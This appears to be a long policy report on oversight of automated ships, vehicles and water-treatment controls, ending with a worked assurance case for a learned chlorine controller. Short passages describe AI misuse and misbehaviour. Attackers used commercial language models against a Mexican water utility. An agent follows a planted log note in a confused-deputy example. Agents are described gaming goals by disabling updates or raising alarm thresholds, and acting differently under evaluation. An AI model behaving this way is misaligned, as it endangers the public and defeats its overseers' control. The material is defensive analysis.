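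A named master can be responsible for a ship but lack the information, time, authority or means to act, a danger that Leite Neves da Luz (2026) calls a "capability gap" in *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*. For example, the law of the sea requires a master to help people in distress, but a master ashore can only turn the ship toward a lifeboat, not pull anyone out of the water. The MASS Code therefore calls for rescue equipment that works without a crew and for a place on board where survivors can stay and talk to the remote centre.

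National law and older conventions, not the code, would determine who pays after an accident and whether a remote master could be prosecuted. A claimant would usually pursue the shipowner first. Under the code, owners should store the ship's data, including records of automated decisions, for at least 30 days. Without those records, a court might be unable to tell whether a master ignored a warning or never received one.

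Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, sees a contradiction in the code because it provides for ships that act without human intervention but also requires human oversight. Her analysis uses a draft, but the final text keeps both provisions. They are compatible if software acts alone while a person stands ready to intervene. It is harder to meet the provision that the crew or remote operators should always be able to take over "without risk to the outcome of the task". The takeover times estimated earlier may make this impossible in a harbour approach.

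### Remote centres and fallbacks

A remote operations centre needs a certificate for each ship it operates. According to DNV's *IMO MSC 111* (2026), the ships' flag states issue these certificates, so a centre that runs ships under three flags must satisfy three administrations. A centre approved for one ship may need a new review before it adds a second. The ship-supervision experiment described earlier supports that caution, though the code sets no maximum number of ships.

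The code also addresses confusion over who has control. Only one location may control the ship at a time, and displays aboard and ashore must clearly show which one. These rules alone would not have prevented the loss of HMNZS Manawanui, where the confusion was about the autopilot.

When a ship leaves its operating envelope and enters one of its predefined fallback states, it should alert the crew and remote operators. Losing a connection can trigger a fallback, and a failure at the remote centre must not put the ship in an unsafe state. The anchor should work automatically or by remote command so that the ship can anchor without a crew. If the fallback isn't enough, the owner's contingency plan applies.

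### The trial phase and the binding code

In December 2026, IMO's Maritime Safety Committee is due to develop a framework for an "experience-building phase", in which countries and companies would submit data from ships that use the voluntary code. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) schedules work on a binding version for 2028, adoption by 1 July 2030 and entry into force on 1 January 2032. DNV reports that the committee may revisit this timetable and can adopt the binding code before the experience-building phase is complete.

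There are so few autonomous ships that counting safe voyages would reveal little. If 20 ships each made 100 voyages a year for two years without a collision (invented figures), those 4,000 voyages would show only that the collision rate is below about one in 1,300 voyages, by the 3/r rule. Leite Neves da Luz suggests testing transfers of command between centres, weak connections, simultaneous alerts from several ships and overrides under time pressure. He expects near misses and failed interventions to be more informative than routine voyages.

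### Approval first, or lessons from supervised use

Dave Cortese, a Democratic state senator in California, has called autonomous vehicles "unfinished technology". His Senate Bill 1246 proposed binding limits on how many vehicles one remote operator may monitor, CBS News reported. Limits set in advance protect people who never agreed to take part in a trial, such as road workers and children at a bus stop. They bind careless companies as well as careful ones. They also don't depend on companies reporting their own failures, and Cruise's reporting was incomplete at first.

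A limit on how many cars one person may assist is hard to set, because the right number depends on how many cars need help at once and how long each request takes. In the earlier invented example, one person could assist about 270 cars on an ordinary day but only 40 during a power cut. Regulators can learn how many requests overlap and how long they last only from cars in service.

Leite Neves da Luz argues for learning from supervised use, although he does not oppose a binding code. He sees the voluntary period as a chance to find out whether remote command works before countries make it law. If IMO had written a rule ten years ago, it might have required the wrong tests, and a shipowner could have passed them all with a master who had no practical way to intervene. But companies that volunteer for a trial may be more careful than others, and if IMO adopts the binding code before the trial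 ends, some of the trial's lessons will come too late to shape it.

Whether regulators should require proof of safety before service or let a system gain experience in service depends mainly on how much harm the first failures would do and whether a supervisor could prevent it. A cargo ship in open water with an experienced crew aboard is a reasonable place to learn, but an airliner full of passengers is not. A robotaxi without a safety driver is closer to the airliner, despite its size, because an error can kill a pedestrian within two seconds. Regulators can also use both approaches for the same system. They can require a binding test of the override, emergency stop and telephone line to the fire service before service, since engineers already know what each must do. For performance in rare conditions, regulators have to extend permission in stages, and each stage is useful only if the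 company must report what went wrong in the last one.

| | Road: United States | Road: Britain and UN Regulation 185 | Aircraft | Ships: IMO code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves it before use? | No federal agency; in California, the DMV and the utilities commission | A national authority | The aviation authority; some drone rules rely more on the operator or manufacturer | The flag state or an organization it recognizes, where the state applies the voluntary code |
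| What must the applicant show? | Federal equipment standards; in California, also test mileage and a safety case | Driving at least as safe as a careful and competent person's | That the worst failures are the rarest; rules for learned software are still in development | The safety expected of a conventional ship |
| Who is answerable while it runs? | Usually the company, under state law | In Britain, the authorized company or licensed operator; elsewhere, national law decides | The pilot in command; increasingly the company for drones | A human master, aboard or ashore; other law decides liability |
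| What does a software change trigger? | A recall if it repairs a safety defect; in California, an application if it changes the permitted operating limits | A check on whether the approval still holds | Approval in proportion to the effect on safety | A survey if it may affect compatibility, security or stability |
| Who can stop it? | NHTSA through a recall, often slowly; California's DMV within days | The authority, by suspending or withdrawing approval | The pilot in flight; the authority by grounding aircraft | The master by override; the flag state by withdrawing the certificate |

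## Water utilities: control failures, intrusions and official guidance on AI

No American authority certifies water plant control software the way aviation authorities certify autopilots, and there appears to be no public collection of accident reports on AI in water utilities. The closest evidence comes from chemical overdoses and computer intrusions at plants where, as far as is known, no AI was in control. In Massachusetts in 2007 and Utah in 2019, workers left a chemical feed in manual mode, and it ran for hours before anyone stopped it.

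National disease records include few such events. *Surveillance for Waterborne Disease Outbreaks Associated with Drinking Water*, by Brunkard, Ailes and colleagues, lists 36 outbreaks in the United States in 2007 and 2008. Only one, the Massachusetts overdose, had a purely chemical cause. Health agencies report outbreaks voluntarily, and an overdose that makes nobody ill isn't counted, so these figures can't show how often dosing equipment fails.

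### Chemical overdoses

Early on 25 April 2007, people in Spencer, Massachusetts, began complaining of burns and irritated skin after showering. The town's plant had put too much sodium hydroxide, or lye, into the water. Waterworks routinely add lye to make water less acidic and protect the pipes, as CBS News' *Lye In Water Blamed For Burns, Rashes* explains.

CDC's *Descriptions of Selected Waterborne Disease Outbreaks Associated with Drinking Water* does not name the town, but its entry for that month attributes the incident to workers leaving the treatment lines on a manual setting after routine maintenance. An alarm went off at the plant overnight, but the plant could not automatically notify staff elsewhere, and they found the problem early the next morning. CDC estimates that 145 people suffered chemical burns. UPI (2007) gave an early count of at least 93 people hospitalized.

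An automatic phone call would probably have brought someone to the plant sooner. A fixed rule that cuts power to the feed pump above a set pH might have made the call unnecessary, as long as manual mode didn't disable the rule too.

The overdose in Sandy, Utah, lasted longer. It began at a well that had not run since 2016 but still had a working fluoride pump. Someone had left the pump in manual mode when staff replaced the well's PLC in December 2018, according to an internal e-mail quoted in *Investigation Report* (Cooper and Wikstrom, 2019), by two lawyers whom the city hired. The pump started at about 6 p.m. on 5 February 2019. The control system had no alarm for this, and a snowstorm kept the operator from making his usual visit the next day.

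The first complaint came almost 23 hours after the fluoride pump started. A city employee suggested that the resident's water softener might be the cause, but the resident didn't have one. More complaints followed the next morning, and an operator checked the control system, which correctly showed that the well was off. A supervisor said the system would not have shown whether the fluoride pump was running. The city's compliance officer went to look and heard the pump as soon as she opened the door, almost 44 hours after it had started.

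A water sample from that day contained 151.5 milligrams of fluoride per litre, about 38 times the federal limit, according to KSL's *Sandy hit with 3 drinking water violations*. County health officials counted 239 people who reported being ill, though they may have counted some of them twice, according to KSL's *Report shows 239 people sickened in Utah fluoride overfeed; investigation continuing*.

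City officials first blamed a power cut. A later engineering review, described in The Salt Lake Tribune's *New report investigates causes, response to Sandy over-fluoridation incident last year* (2020), found a different trigger. The pump was in manual mode, and a flow-sensing safety switch was giving a false indication. Someone cleared a communication alarm at the well, which also cleared the flow-switch alarm, and the pump started. Deseret News adds that a visual alert had been removed for reasons the city could not explain. The two newspapers disagree on whether the review found the switch itself faulty.

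Cooper and Wikstrom say it should be possible to wire the fluoride pump so that it can run without the well pump only for as long as a calibration takes. The control system also recorded the weight of the fluoride tank, so it could have used that to raise an alarm. The tank lost 140 pounds, or about 3.2 pounds an hour if the rate was steady. At that rate, an alarm set to sound after a loss of 5 pounds with the well off would have caught the fault in under two hours.

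Automatic protection can fail as well. In June 2021, a customer in Oxford, Massachusetts, reported "slippery" water and a rash. The water company found a pH of 10 in parts of its network, against a normal range of 7 to 7.5. Each step on the pH scale is a factor of ten, so the water held roughly 300 to 1,000 times as much hydroxide as usual. A valve had malfunctioned, and a pH probe that should have stopped the pumps failed to detect the overdose, according to WaterWorld's *Mass. penalizes Aquarion Water Company for drinking water violation*. A second probe could have exposed the fault in the first. After the Spencer overdose, the utility that serves the Boston area told customers that it had such backup analysers, connected to a control room staffed at all hours (MWRA, 2007).

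A controller trained to keep pH steady could have made such an overdose harder to notice by cutting back another chemical to compensate. Bainbridge warned about this kind of masking.

### Intrusions

In July 2026, attackers disrupted control equipment at more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota. The state's IT agency dated the attack to 26 and 27 July and did not ask residents to change how they used water, according to Water Technology's *Minnesota Water Systems Hit by Coordinated Cyberattack*. MPR News' *Officials in Minnesota cities say cyberattacks targeted water systems* (2026) reported that Braham's treatment plant went offline. The state's count of affected systems includes those where service continued.

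Stengle and Tucker (2026) report in *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town's water plant* that a water tower kept the town supplied while its plant was down. A tower feeds the pipes by gravity, so it doesn't need a working controller until it runs low.

By early August, utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents, according to the University of Minnesota Water Resources Center's *Cyberattacks in Minnesota expose vulnerability of U.S. water systems* (2026). Some had lost pressure or flooded. The FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) explains that the damage depended partly on whether the affected device controlled equipment or only monitored it, and on whether staff could switch to manual operation. American intelligence officials suspected Iran but had not reached a definite conclusion,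 according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Federal agencies had warned in April of a continuing threat from attackers linked to Iran (EPA, 2026).

None of these accounts describes AI as part of the Minnesota attack. Investigators did find that an attacker had used AI in an earlier intrusion at the water and drainage utility that serves Monterrey, Mexico. Dragos, which sells security for industrial plants, examined the evidence with another firm, Gambit Security. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes the intrusion as part of a wider campaign against Mexican government organizations between December 2025 and February 2026. The unidentified attacker used two commercial language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT, for much of the work.

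The attacker got into the utility's office systems and tried to reach the plant's systems, but failed. Dragos found no evidence that the plant's systems were compromised. WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* reports that the AI models provided no new way of attacking industrial equipment but made known methods much faster to use. Claude also identified, without being told, that one of the systems it found might lead to the plant. A utility therefore can't rely on intruders being ignorant of waterworks, which makes the separation between its office and plant networks more important.

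The best-known reported intrusion in the sector, in Oldsmar, Florida, may have been an employee's mistake. On 5 February 2021, an operator saw the setting for sodium hydroxide jump from about 100 parts per million to 11,100 and immediately changed it back. The county sheriff announced that an intruder had raised the setting. In 2023, a former city manager said an employee had done it by mistake, and the FBI said it had not been able to confirm a targeted intrusion.

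The dispute over who changed the setting matters for counting attacks but much less for designing a plant. An operator noticed the change and corrected it, and officials said the water would have taken more than a day to reach customers, with other checks on the way. A fixed upper limit on the dose would have rejected a value 111 times the normal one, whether an intruder, an employee or an AI agent entered it.

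### Guidance on AI in plants

In December 2025, CISA, ASD's ACSC and seven other agencies published joint guidance on AI in operational technology. Their firmest advice is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". Their reasons are that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions alone and that a language model can mislead the operator with a plausible but false answer.

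It isn't always clear what counts as a safety decision. In the *WaterAdmin* simulation, the language model only forecast demand, but a forecast that is too low can still lead to unsafe pressure. A utility that followed the advice strictly would therefore have to consider the effects of a wrong forecast, even if the language model never sends a command.

The agencies also recommend that the plant push data out to the AI system, so that the system never has standing access to the plant network. If the tank's level readings travel through a one-way link, an intruder who takes over an outside forecasting service can't use that link to start the pump. The service can't start the pump either, so a person has to read its advice and act on it, as operators did at the three wastewater plants that tested software as an adviser. A one-way link out of the plant isn't enough for a controller such as RLTune,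 which needs a path for its commands.

The agencies don't rule out such controllers, but they advise plants to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, because problems can grow before operators notice them. An operator can't examine every small adjustment, so the agencies suggest using safety thresholds or readings from other sensors to decide when a person has to step in. The 10% limit on dose changes that Dhanasekar and Moskovitz propose could be one such threshold.

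Operators also need to know how many of the software's alarms will be false. If a model checks a plant for faults every hour and wrongly flags 1% of normal hours, it will raise about 88 false alarms a year. If the plant has two real faults a year and the model catches both, only one alarm in 45 is real. An operator who has answered 40 false alarms may reasonably doubt the next one. The agencies therefore advise comparing the number of false alarms with the number of real events, not just quoting an error rate.

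### When to take control away from the AI

Under the guidance, plants should set thresholds for returning from AI to conventional automation or manual control. For the tank, the utility might go back to the fixed pump rule if the water level fell below 1.8 metres or rose above 4.2 metres, or if the demand forecast had been wrong by more than 20% for three hours. The forecast threshold could reveal a failing model before the water level changed much. The level threshold would still need an independent check in case the level sensor got stuck.

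Returning to manual control has its own risks. In Minnesota and the other affected states, utilities that could run equipment by hand were better able to limit the damage. But manual mode was part of the cause in Spencer and Sandy, because it let chemical feeds run without their normal automatic control when nobody was there to control them.

To make manual control a safe fallback, the dose limit and the interlock between the pumps should therefore keep working in every mode, and the control room should prominently show which equipment is in manual. A time limit would also help. If a calibration takes ten minutes, a fixed timer could stop the chemical pump after 15 unless someone at the pump restarted it.

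Staff must also still be able to run the plant by hand. The agencies warn that reliance on AI can erode these skills, and recommend teaching operators to check its output against other sensors and their own senses. In Sandy, the officer who heard the pump at the door learned more than her colleague had from the control system. A plant that reduces site visits because its software works well loses this kind of check.

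The agencies suggest that a utility's contracts with suppliers let it switch AI features off, and that it ask whether the product can work without a constant internet connection. They also suggest logging the AI's actions under a separate identity, so that an investigator can tell whether a person or the software changed a dose. All of this advice is voluntary. The agencies add that existing international AI standards mostly concern office systems, so a utility can't simply ask for a product certified to an established standard for plants.

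### Guidance on language-model agents

The May 2026 guidance from ASD's ACSC and its partners, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, is stricter about where to begin. It advises organizations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to critical systems. It also advises them to consider whether they could simplify or drop the task. DC Water's use of language models to summarize suppliers' bids comes close to following this advice, as long as staff check the summaries and the model can't place an order, but using an agent to close valves during a burst would not.

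The main safeguard is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the permissions its task requires. The agent in the tank example needs to read its data sources and propose a target level. It does not need to change the chlorine dose, edit alarm settings or write directly to the pump's PLC, so the utility should make those actions impossible instead of telling the agent to avoid them.

Someone with few permissions can also get a trusted program with more permissions to act for them, which security engineers call the confused deputy problem. For example, a contractor is allowed to write in the shift log but not to change the tank's target level. If the agent treats a note in the log as an instruction, the contractor can change the level through the agent, and the records will show only a routine action by a trusted program. The partners warn that such records can delay detection. They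 also criticize systems that check an agent's permissions only at start-up and rely on that result for every later request.

Even without an attacker, an agent can cause harm by meeting its goal in the wrong way. In the partners' example, an agent told to maximize a system's uptime might disable security updates to avoid restarts. A waterworks agent told to reduce the number of alarms might raise the alarm thresholds. The partners warn that agents can behave differently under evaluation, so tests before deployment may not reveal this problem.

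There are few records of AI controlling a water plant, so both sets of guidance are based mainly on the agencies' judgement and on experience with other computer systems. This is a reason to be cautious about the advice as well as the technology. Some restrictions may prove unnecessary for a slow task with a good backup, such as setting a tank's target level between fixed limits.

### American drinking-water law and operator licences

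The Safe Drinking Water Act of 1974 lets EPA set contaminant limits and treatment rules, which states usually enforce. The Act covers public systems, which have at least 15 connections or regularly serve at least 25 people, but not smaller private wells. It mainly regulates the water that leaves a plant, and doesn't require a machine-learning controller to pass any test before it chooses a chemical dose. States review plans to build or substantially change a plant, and can ask about its controls then.

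This approach works poorly for brief overdoses. Routine samples may miss a fault that lasts one night, and EPA's national pH range of 6.5 to 8.5 is only a recommendation. When a utility discovers a danger that could seriously harm people after short exposure, it must warn the public within 24 hours. Utah cited Sandy for failing to give proper notice as well as for exceeding the fluoride limit.

EPA's guidelines for state licensing programmes require everyone who makes water treatment decisions that affect public health to hold a certificate, and a certified operator must be available for each shift. States set the grades of licence, with harder examinations and more experience required for more complex plants. An operator who can be reached by telephone can count as available, so a plant may run unattended overnight.

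The guidelines date from 1999 and don't define what it means for software to make such a decision. If a learned controller sets the dose while the certified operator is asleep, the operator is still responsible for a decision they didn't make. A state could settle this by requiring the operator to approve the limits within which the controller may act. It could also require operators to take an exam on how the controller can fail, since knowing the chemistry wouldn't be enough to recognize a bad model.

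Ten American states and Ontario have jointly recommended standards for surface-water plants that run unattended. The standards call for automatic shutdown after a major alarm and forbid automatic restart. The restart rule addresses the kind of event that happened in Sandy, where clearing an alarm started a pump, though the standards were written for surface-water plants and not for a well like Sandy's.

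Cybersecurity rules for water systems vary by system size and state. Federal law requires community systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including those to computers and automated controls, and to prepare an emergency plan. Most community systems are too small to be covered. EPA told states in 2023 to include cybersecurity in their regular inspections, but withdrew the instruction after three states and two water associations challenged it in court. Massachusetts requires public water systems to complete a cyber assessment and plan for sabotage (MassDEP, 2025).

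### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classes AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in the supply of water or the management of road traffic. Systems that follow only rules written by people fall outside the Act's definition of AI, so the Act would not have applied to a conventional dosing controller of the kind Spencer or Sandy might have used.

The meaning of "safety component" is less clear. The definition in the 2024 text includes a component whose failure endangers people's health, which seems to cover a model that sets a chlorine dose. But an explanatory passage describes safety components of infrastructure as things that protect it without being necessary for it to function, such as a system that monitors water pressure. On that reading, the high-risk class could include a model that only monitors pressure but exclude a learned controller that runs the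 pumps.

Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, document the data and testing, and design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard its output and stop it safely. The Act also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. A utility that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. In a waterworks, the stop control should hand the pumps to a simpler controller instead of shutting them down.

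The Act could also begin to fill the gap in accident reports. A developer must report serious harm to health within 15 days, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days. The reports go to national authorities, so outsiders will learn from them only if those authorities publish something. High-risk systems for infrastructure are also listed in national registers instead of the EU database.

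None of these high-risk duties applies yet. Those for uses such as water supply were due in August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products a year later. An amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Most of the Act doesn't apply directly to vehicles, aircraft and marine equipment. Instead, the European Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes new rules under the existing laws for each kind of product. EASA's proposals for trustworthy AI are part of that work.

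| System | Treatment under the EU AI Act |
|---|---|
| Learned model that sets a chlorine dose | High-risk if it counts as a safety component; duties from December 2027 |
| AI safety component in road traffic management | High-risk; duties from December 2027 |
| Driving software in a robotaxi | Through EU vehicle-approval law |
| Learned system aboard an aircraft | Through EU aviation law |
| AI in ship equipment covered by EU law | Through EU marine-equipment law |
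| Pump rule written by an engineer | Outside the Act |

A city could therefore have different duties for its traffic-control software than for the software that drives cars on its streets, even if both use similar models.

### How much to automate

The case for more automation is strongest in small systems. Brunkard and colleagues counted 51,651 community water systems in the United States, of which only 8% served more than 10,000 people. The other 92% served fewer than 1,500 people each on average. The University of Minnesota Water Resources Center describes an ageing workforce and too little money for the expertise that city water systems need.

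Staffing a control room at all hours takes 168 hours a week, or about five people once holidays and illness are included. If each costs $80,000 a year (an invented figure), a system with 1,400 customers would pay about $286 per customer a year. Few small towns would accept that, so their alternative to automation is often an unattended plant, like the ones in Spencer and Sandy, rather than one with an attentive operator.

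But this argument is stronger for interlocks and telephone alarms than for AI. They address the failures that hurt people in Spencer and Sandy, and an engineer can test each one in an afternoon. A learned controller might save energy or detect a slow fault that no one had written a rule for, but it needs good sensor data, regular checks and someone who can tell when it has drifted. Small systems are short of people with that skill, and the agencies advise utilities to consider whether they can maintain an AI system before buying one.

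Consultants also urge caution. A utility could follow Dhanasekar and Moskovitz's staged approach by letting a learned controller make recommendations for a year while the fixed rule runs the pumps. The utility would then know how often the controller and the rule disagreed and which was right, though only for conditions that occurred that year.

Small systems could also share operators. If 20 towns with 1,400 customers each paid for one control room, the cost in the example would fall to about $14 per customer, and an operator would be awake to respond to alarms at night. The towns would depend on the same staff and remote link, so a single intrusion could reach all 20. Each plant would still need its own dose limits and a way to run without the link.

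## What an assurance case would need to cover in each sector

Engineers could write a convincing assurance case today for a learned controller that doses chlorine, although American drinking-water law doesn't require one. A simple device outside the software can cap the dose, and the water usually stays in the tank long enough for someone to act. A convincing case is harder to make for robotaxis, delivery drones and remotely supervised ships, because no simple device can cap the harm from bad steering. Nobody can currently make a convincing case for a language-model agent with broad access to a plant's controls, because nobody can show that it will ignore instructions hidden in what it reads.

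### Claims, arguments, evidence and doubts

An assurance case begins with a claim about one system in one setting. An argument then breaks that claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough to test, and explains why the small claims together establish the large one. Suppose a utility claims that its tank won't overflow and offers 500 successful bench tests of the float switch as evidence. The tests support the claim only if someone explains why the switch will also work in a cold, wet tank. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticize an assurance case for an AI model that went straight from claim to evidence without such an argument.

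They also stress that engineers should start the case when development starts and keep it up to date until the system is taken out of service. An aircraft engine's safety depends on decisions made throughout its development, not only on passing its tests.

Engineers call a recorded doubt a defeater. For example, ice could jam the float switch. The utility can test the switch in freezing water, add a heater, or accept the remaining risk and record it. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard card for each doubt, which records who raised it, where it applies, how the team dealt with it, what risk remains and which events should reopen it. The card is based on 46 papers, but the paper describes its use on only two systems.

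*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) works through a claim that monitoring detects every new kind of cyberattack within a day. In its example, the evidence shows that monitoring detects the attacks but leaves doubt about how quickly. The method it applies doesn't set a threshold for how much evidence is enough, so a utility and its reviewer should agree on thresholds before they see any results.

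### The main standards and what they leave out

UL 4600 is an American standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision. The latest edition listed is the third, which added trucks in March 2023. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) says the standard calls for a safety case, an assurance case about safety. The standard lists topics for developers to consider but sets no acceptable crash rate. UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) describes the requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient". The standard also excludes most details of information security.

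SAE International and EUROCAE, a European standards body, are jointly writing a document on learned software in aviation, designated ARP6983 and ED-324. They had aimed to publish it in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* lists it as a draft due on 31 December. According to *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, the document covers the training data, the design of the model and the move from the training computer to the aircraft's hardware.

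The first release will apply only to software whose failure would have major or minor effects, because the committee has not agreed on guidance for hazardous or catastrophic effects. This restriction protects passengers only if the severity rating is right, but Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major". Bezzecchi and colleagues add that the FAA is concerned that the draft emphasizes how developers build a model rather than how the finished model performs. EUROCAE plans a separate analysis of reinforcement learning for June 2027.

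IEC 61508 is the basic standard for electronic systems that carry out safety functions in any industry. Its 2010 edition is still in force. IEC, the international body for electrical standards, closed voting on the third edition on 13 November 2026, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

BSI's draft *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3* sorts AI software into classes by how well engineers can assure it. Its scope covers class I, where existing methods are enough, and class II, where developers must also follow ISO/IEC TS 22440, but not class III, for which there are no adequate methods. The worked examples for TS 22440 were still in committee draft in April 2026. ED3's draft scope also excludes detailed requirements on human factors, so a utility has to look elsewhere for evidence that an operator can respond to an alarm.

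IEC 61511, currently in its 2016 edition with a 2017 amendment, applies the same approach to process plants. It covers the safety instrumented system, which consists of the sensors, logic and valves that bring a plant to a safe state when ordinary control fails. It doesn't explain how to show that a learned controller chooses good doses. A technical report by ISO (2024) describes an arrangement that fits this scope, in which a safety function without AI protects equipment that AI controls.

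DNV is a classification society, a company that writes technical rules for ships and inspects them. Since January 2025 it has offered class notations, or labels of compliance, for autonomous and remotely operated ships. The notations aim to make these ships at least as safe as conventional ones, according to DNV's *Ensuring the safety of autonomous shipping*. Flag and coastal states still give final approval, according to IIMS's *DNV launches family of class notations on autonomous shipping*. The notations give owners a common set of requirements but can't make up for the lack of a long service record.

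### A chlorine controller for one town

This example uses the town and tank from the earlier overdose example. The tank contains 200 cubic metres of water, demand is 100 cubic metres an hour and the normal chlorine level is 1 mg/L. A learned controller sets the dose every minute from the flow, the temperature and the readings of two chlorine analysers. The plant is hypothetical, so a real utility would need to replace the figures with its own.

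The top claim is that, while the plant stays within its operating limits, the controller will not cause water to leave the tank with more than 4 mg/L of chlorine or less than 0.2 mg/L. American rules for surface-water systems use the lower figure as the minimum for water entering the pipes. The argument could divide the claim like this:

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Doubt that remains |
|---|---|---|
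| Fixed logic detects when the plant leaves its limits | Tests with a false reading at each limit | A condition that no sensor measures |
| A separate device caps the dose | The dosing pump's measured maximum output | A delivery of stronger chlorine solution |
| Cross-checks expose a false chlorine reading | Tests with each analyser fouled or disconnected | Slow drift in both analysers |
| The fallback keeps the water safe | Monthly switches to it | A sudden change in the source water |
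| An operator responds in time | Unannounced night drills | Two emergencies at once |
| The controller can change only the dose | Attempts to make it write other settings | The supplier's maintenance account |
| Updates don't bring back old faults | Replays of recorded days | A fault unlike any on record |
| The controller rarely fails dangerously | A trial, then years of service | A flood or drought that the trial missed |

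### Operating limits and the cap

The operating limits might be an inflow of 75 to 150 cubic metres an hour, at least 2 metres of water in the tank, a water temperature within the range of the training data, and analysers that staff have calibrated in the past week. Fixed logic checks these limits every minute and takes over dosing from the controller when the plant is outside them. Each limit needs a sensor or a person to check it. For example, ammonia from farm runoff uses up chlorine, and a plant without an ammonia sensor could leave its limits without anyone knowing.

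The simplest cap is a dosing pump too small to do much harm. One milligram per litre is one gram per cubic metre, so a pump that delivers at most 300 grams of chlorine an hour can't exceed

300/100 = 3 mg/L

at the normal flow, or 4 mg/L at 75 cubic metres an hour. Below that flow, a separate switch should cut power to both the dosing pump and the water pump, and the tank can supply the town for up to two hours. This also prevents the fault in Sandy, where a chemical pump ran while the well was off. Neither device needs the controller's software or network, and a supplier can't change them remotely. But a delivery of chlorine solution at twice the usual strength would double the cap, so staff have to test each delivery.

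Under IEC 61511, engineers may not assume that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours (about 11 years) unless they built it to the standard. A claim of less than one dangerous failure in ten years is therefore close to what they could assume for a conventional controller. If the cap fails on one demand in 100, independently of the controller, the two fail together about once in 1,000 years. If 10% of the controller's failures come from something that also disables the cap, such as a flooded electrical cabinet, they fail together about once in 90 years.

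The cap doesn't protect against too little chlorine. A minimum dose would help but couldn't guarantee safe water, because chlorine reacts with organic matter. The same dose might leave 0.4 mg/L in the water one day and almost none after a storm, so protection against low chlorine has to come from the sensors.

### Sensors, fallback and response time

If the same deposit coated both analysers and made them read five times too high, a controller aiming for 1 mg/L would cut the real level to 0.2 mg/L, and the analysers would still agree. The weight of the chlorine container gives independent evidence. At 1 mg/L and normal flow, the plant uses 100 grams of chlorine an hour, or 800 grams of a 12.5% solution. With this fault, the container would lose only 160 grams an hour.

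Weight shows how much chlorine went into the water but not how much remains after it reacts, so staff should also test samples by hand. When the measurements disagree, the software can't reliably determine which is right, so it should switch to the fallback and call an operator instead of averaging the measurements.

The fallback is a fixed rule that adds one gram of chlorine per cubic metre of flow and does not use the analyser readings. Holding the last dose would be worse, because that dose may be wrong. The fixed rule should be safe for a few hours, but it can't raise the dose if the source water starts to use up more chlorine.

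An operator still has to be able to respond in time if the cap fails. In the earlier overdose example, the water took 49 minutes to reach 4 mg/L, and the alarm left 35 of those minutes to respond. An operator on call at home might need 5 minutes to answer, 10 to get ready and 25 to drive to the plant. That totals 40 minutes, which is five minutes too long. If the utility keeps the tank at 3 metres overnight, the operator has 52 minutes after the alarm. Underdosing develops more slowly. If dosing stops with 2 metres in the tank, an alarm at 0.5 mg/L leaves about 110 minutes before the level falls to 0.2 mg/L, ignoring chlorine decay.

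Unannounced drills could test the response time. Sixty night drills without a late arrival would show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 5% of responses are late, but running them would take five years at one drill a month.

### Permissions, changes and withdrawal

The controller should be able to send only one number, the dose, to the PLC. It should have no access to alarm settings, the fallback or its own logs. The supplier can receive data through an outgoing link, but can install updates only when plant staff open a connection.

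The utility should reopen the case whenever it retrains the model, installs a new type of analyser or adds a well. Before giving a retrained model authority to act, it should test the model on data from a stored set of days that includes every past fault. IEC has added requirements for this kind of regression testing to the software part of the new IEC 61508. If a controller keeps learning in service, these tests go out of date almost immediately, so the utility should freeze the model and treat each retraining as a new version.

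For the first year, the fixed rule should set the dose while the controller's choices are only logged. This trial can't show how the controller responds to the effects of its own mistakes, because its choices aren't applied to the plant. In the next stage, the controller could set the dose up to 10% above or below the fixed rule's, but only during staffed hours.

The operator on duty should be able to withdraw the controller's authority at any time without asking a manager. The case should also name events that withdraw that authority automatically, such as two requests above the cap in one month. If the trial showed an average of one such request a year, two would fall in the same month by chance in only about 4% of years. The utility should decide before the trial who may restore the controller's authority, because there may later be pressure to recover the energy or chemical savings.

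### Thirty plant-years

By the 3/r rule, the utility needs about 30 plant-years without a dangerous failure to show, with 95% confidence, that such failures happen less than once in ten years. A dangerous failure here is a request for an unsafe dose, even if the cap blocks it. One failure during the test would raise the requirement to about 47 plant-years. A single town would probably have replaced the software long before then, but 30 towns could finish in a year if it is fair to pool their results.

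The towns should use the same frozen version of the controller, with the same types of sensor and similar water and flows. They also need to use the same definition of a failure, report every failure, and agree on which plants are in the pool before seeing any results, so that a supplier can't leave out the plants that did badly.

Even then, plants that share a river may add little evidence about rare conditions. Suppose a flood that causes the controller to make errors occurs on average once in 20 years. If all 30 plants draw from the same river, a one-year trial has a 95% chance of including no such flood. If they draw from 30 rivers that flood independently, the chance is only 22%.

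Pooling can also hide one bad plant. If 29 controllers never fail and one has a dangerous failure once a year on average, the pooled rate is one failure in 30 plant-years, well within the claim. There is also a 37% chance that the trial would show no failures at all. Each town therefore still needs its own trial and its own cap.

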